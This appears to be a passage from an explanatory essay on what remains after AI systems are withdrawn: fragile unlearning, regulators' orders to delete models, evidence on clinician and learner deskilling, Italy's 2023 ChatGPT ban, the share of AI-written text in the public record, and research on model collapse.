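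Another test from 2024, by Zhang and colleagues, required less of an attacker. People often round a model's weights to fewer digits so it can run on cheaper computers. After unlearning, the models still had about 21 per cent of the knowledge they were supposed to forget, and this rose to about 83 per cent after rounding. The unlearning had changed the weights so little that rounding removed most of the change.

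Methods developed since then may hold up better, and they can be less robust when a developer hosts its own model. Users of a hosted model cannot retrain or round the weights, so reliably suppressing the information may be enough to protect someone's privacy. Suppression is much weaker for an open-weight model, and people who downloaded the earlier version still have the information. This is one reason that leaving hazardous material out before training, as O'Brien and colleagues did, is more promising than trying to remove it later.

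Regulators have sometimes ordered companies to delete entire models. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission accused Everalbum of misleading users of its photo app about face recognition, and the settlement required the company to delete the models it had built from their pictures. The commission imposed similar terms in 2022 on the company once called Weight Watchers, whose app had collected children's data without their parents' permission. In 2023 it did the same with Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain whose face-recognition system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters.

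These orders take away what a company gained by misusing data, so they are a stronger deterrent than deleting the data alone. They don't stop the company from training a replacement on lawfully obtained data, or undo harm a model has already caused, such as the humiliation of a Rite Aid customer whom staff followed around the shop. The companies affected had fairly specialised models. Deleting a general-purpose model that millions of people use at work would be much more disruptive, and a court might hesitate to order it over one person's data.

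### Whether people can still do the work

A government or company that withdraws an AI system usually expects people to take over again. Some evidence from medicine suggests they may do the work less well than before. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks inside the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and software can now mark suspicious spots on the screen.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy. The study compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors did without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 procedures before (28.4 per cent) and 145 of 648 after (22.4 per cent). This fall of about 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence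 interval 1.6 to 10.5) is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

But the researchers did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, so the two groups of patients may have differed. The centres may have seen healthier patients in the second period, or been busier. The decline remained after statistical adjustment, but that can only account for differences the researchers recorded. The study also covered only one country and two short periods. The review found no other direct evidence of this kind of deskilling in clinicians.

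Even if the software caused the decline, the doctors may not have lost any ability. They might have become used to its help and looked less carefully without it. They could correct that within days of being warned about it, but would need retraining if they had forgotten what a flat adenoma looks like. The detection rate alone doesn't show which of these happened.

Other studies of the same software complicate the result. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared the later, independent work of six endoscopists and reported better results for those who had trained with AI. With so few people, differences in talent could explain the finding, but software that points out growths could plausibly also teach beginners to recognise them. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy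 among endoscopists*, which used Norway's national endoscopy registry, notes that there is still little evidence on whether the software improves or erodes doctors' skills over time, and that recent studies in ordinary practice have questioned whether it increases detection at all.

Trials outside medicine can isolate a cause better because researchers can randomly assign who uses AI. In one, Bastani and colleagues gave some secondary-school students in Turkey access to GPT-4 while they practised mathematics, then tested everyone without it. Students who had used an ordinary chatbot scored 17 per cent lower than those who had practised without AI. Students whose chatbot gave hints instead of answers did about as well as the group that had practised without AI.

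Shen and Tamkin reported a similar result for programmers in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026). They asked 52 mostly junior software engineers to complete tasks with a programming library that was new to them. Those who could use an AI assistant averaged 50 per cent on a test afterwards, compared with 67 per cent for the others.

Both trials tested people learning something new, so they show that people can fail to gain a skill when a machine does the practice for them, not that experienced people lose skills they already have. The Turkish students who kept practising, with a chatbot that gave hints, were a separate group that did as well as the students without AI all along. Park and colleagues claim that these students "recovered fully" and take this as support for their model, in which lost ability barely returns, but the students had not declined in the first place.

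Researchers could measure recovery by testing people before they use AI, after months of use, and repeatedly after the AI is taken away. The Polish study measured only a decline, because the centres kept the software in routine use after introducing it. Older research on memory gives a reason to expect at least some recovery. In the 1880s the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus memorised lists of nonsense syllables, waited until he had forgotten them, and found that he could relearn them faster than he had first learned them. If the same holds for clinical skill, a doctor who has lost some of it should regain it faster than a beginner acquires it. That would not help a new doctor who had never learned to work without the software.

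### When a country lost ChatGPT

Italy is a rare case of a whole country suddenly losing an AI product. At the end of March 2023 its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there. It restored access about four weeks later, after making changes such as letting users object to the use of their data in training.

David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky used Italy's ban on ChatGPT to study how much programmers depended on the chatbot. They compared the output of more than 8,000 GitHub users in Italy and other European countries. The Italians' output fell by about half relative to the others' in the first two working days after the ban, then recovered.

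Kreitmeir and Raschky also found that Italians made more use of tools for getting round internet blocks, so many of the programmers may have recovered by going back to ChatGPT rather than by quickly relearning to work alone. ChatGPT was only four months old, so few people could have lost a skill by then.

The reported 50 per cent drop in output is uncertain. In a later analysis of more than 36,000 users, Kreitmeir and Raschky found that the ban briefly increased the quantity and quality of less experienced programmers' work, while experienced programmers did less on routine tasks. Perhaps beginners had been losing time to bad advice from the chatbot. The change from a sharp fall for everyone to a mixture of gains and losses suggests that the result depends heavily on which users and which measure of output the researchers chose.

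The Italian ban is better evidence about enforcement. A regulator could get the company to block a hosted product almost immediately, but determined users could still reach it from abroad. A similar ban today would interrupt far more work, and people could switch to running an open-weight model on their own computers.

### AI text in the public record

The text a model has written also remains after the model is withdrawn. Much of it is not labelled as AI-generated, so researchers have to estimate how much there is. Kobak and colleagues searched more than 15 million biomedical abstracts for words that chatbots overuse, such as "delves". From the sudden rise in these words, they estimated that authors had used language models on at least 13.5 per cent of the abstracts published in 2024.

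Wikipedia had a lower share. Brooks and colleagues set detection software to flag only 1 per cent of articles from before ChatGPT, and it flagged more than 5 per cent of those added to the English edition in August 2024. These measurements count different things, since an abstract can be on Kobak's list because its author had a chatbot correct the grammar, whereas a flagged encyclopaedia entry may be mostly machine-written. The measurements are two years old, and the present shares are probably higher.

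Nobody can cleanly remove the text that AI systems leave behind. Suppose 100,000 of a million documents are AI-written, and a detector catches 90 per cent of them while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of the human documents. Deleting everything it flags would leave 10,000 AI documents and destroy 9,000 human ones. The AI share would fall from 10 per cent to about 1.1 per cent, which may be good enough for training a model but would not help the people whose writing was deleted. Detectors may also become less accurate as models write more like people.

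Some researchers fear that AI-generated text on the web will damage later models trained on it. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, then trained each new model on the previous one's output. The models got steadily worse. Given an opening passage about medieval church towers, the ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

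When models are trained on the output of earlier models, rare information disappears first. If a fact appears in one document in 1,000 and a model writes 1,000 documents at random, there is about a 37 per cent chance that none of them includes it. If none does, the next model trained on them cannot learn the fact, and neither can any model trained on that model's output. Errors also build up, because each model copies the mistakes of the one before it.

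Gerstgrasser and colleagues objected in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that this experiment discards most or all of the original text, whereas on the web new text is added to the old. When they kept the original data and added each generation's output to it, the models did not collapse.

They also proved a version of this for a simple statistical model. If each generation's data replaces the last, the error after *n* generations is *n* times the error of the first. If the data accumulate, it is multiplied instead by at most

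1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²

After ten generations, the error is 10 times the original in the first case and no more than about 1.55 times in the second. However many generations follow, the error in the second case never exceeds *π*²/6, or about 1.64, times the original.

Later work falls between these two results. Developers cannot train on all the data that accumulates, so Kazdan and colleagues trained each model on a fixed-size sample of the growing collection. Performance declined slowly instead of collapsing. In *Strong Model Collapse* (2024), Dohmatob and colleagues found that even a small constant share of AI data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. This damage is less dramatic, but it matters to an industry that has relied on larger training sets.

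Gerstgrasser's assumption that AI text accumulates alongside older human text is closer to reality than Shumailov's assumption that it replaces that text, because the old web has not vanished. Neither paper accounts for people choosing what to publish. If someone asks a chatbot for five drafts, then corrects and posts the best one, that text will be better than a random sample of the model's output. Leading models continued to improve through 2026, so any damage from AI text has not yet outweighed developers' other advances.

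Developers can also go back to copies of the web saved before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, but those copies contain nothing about later events. A similar collection of purely human writing from the years since then can exist only if somebody recorded at the time who, or what, wrote each document.
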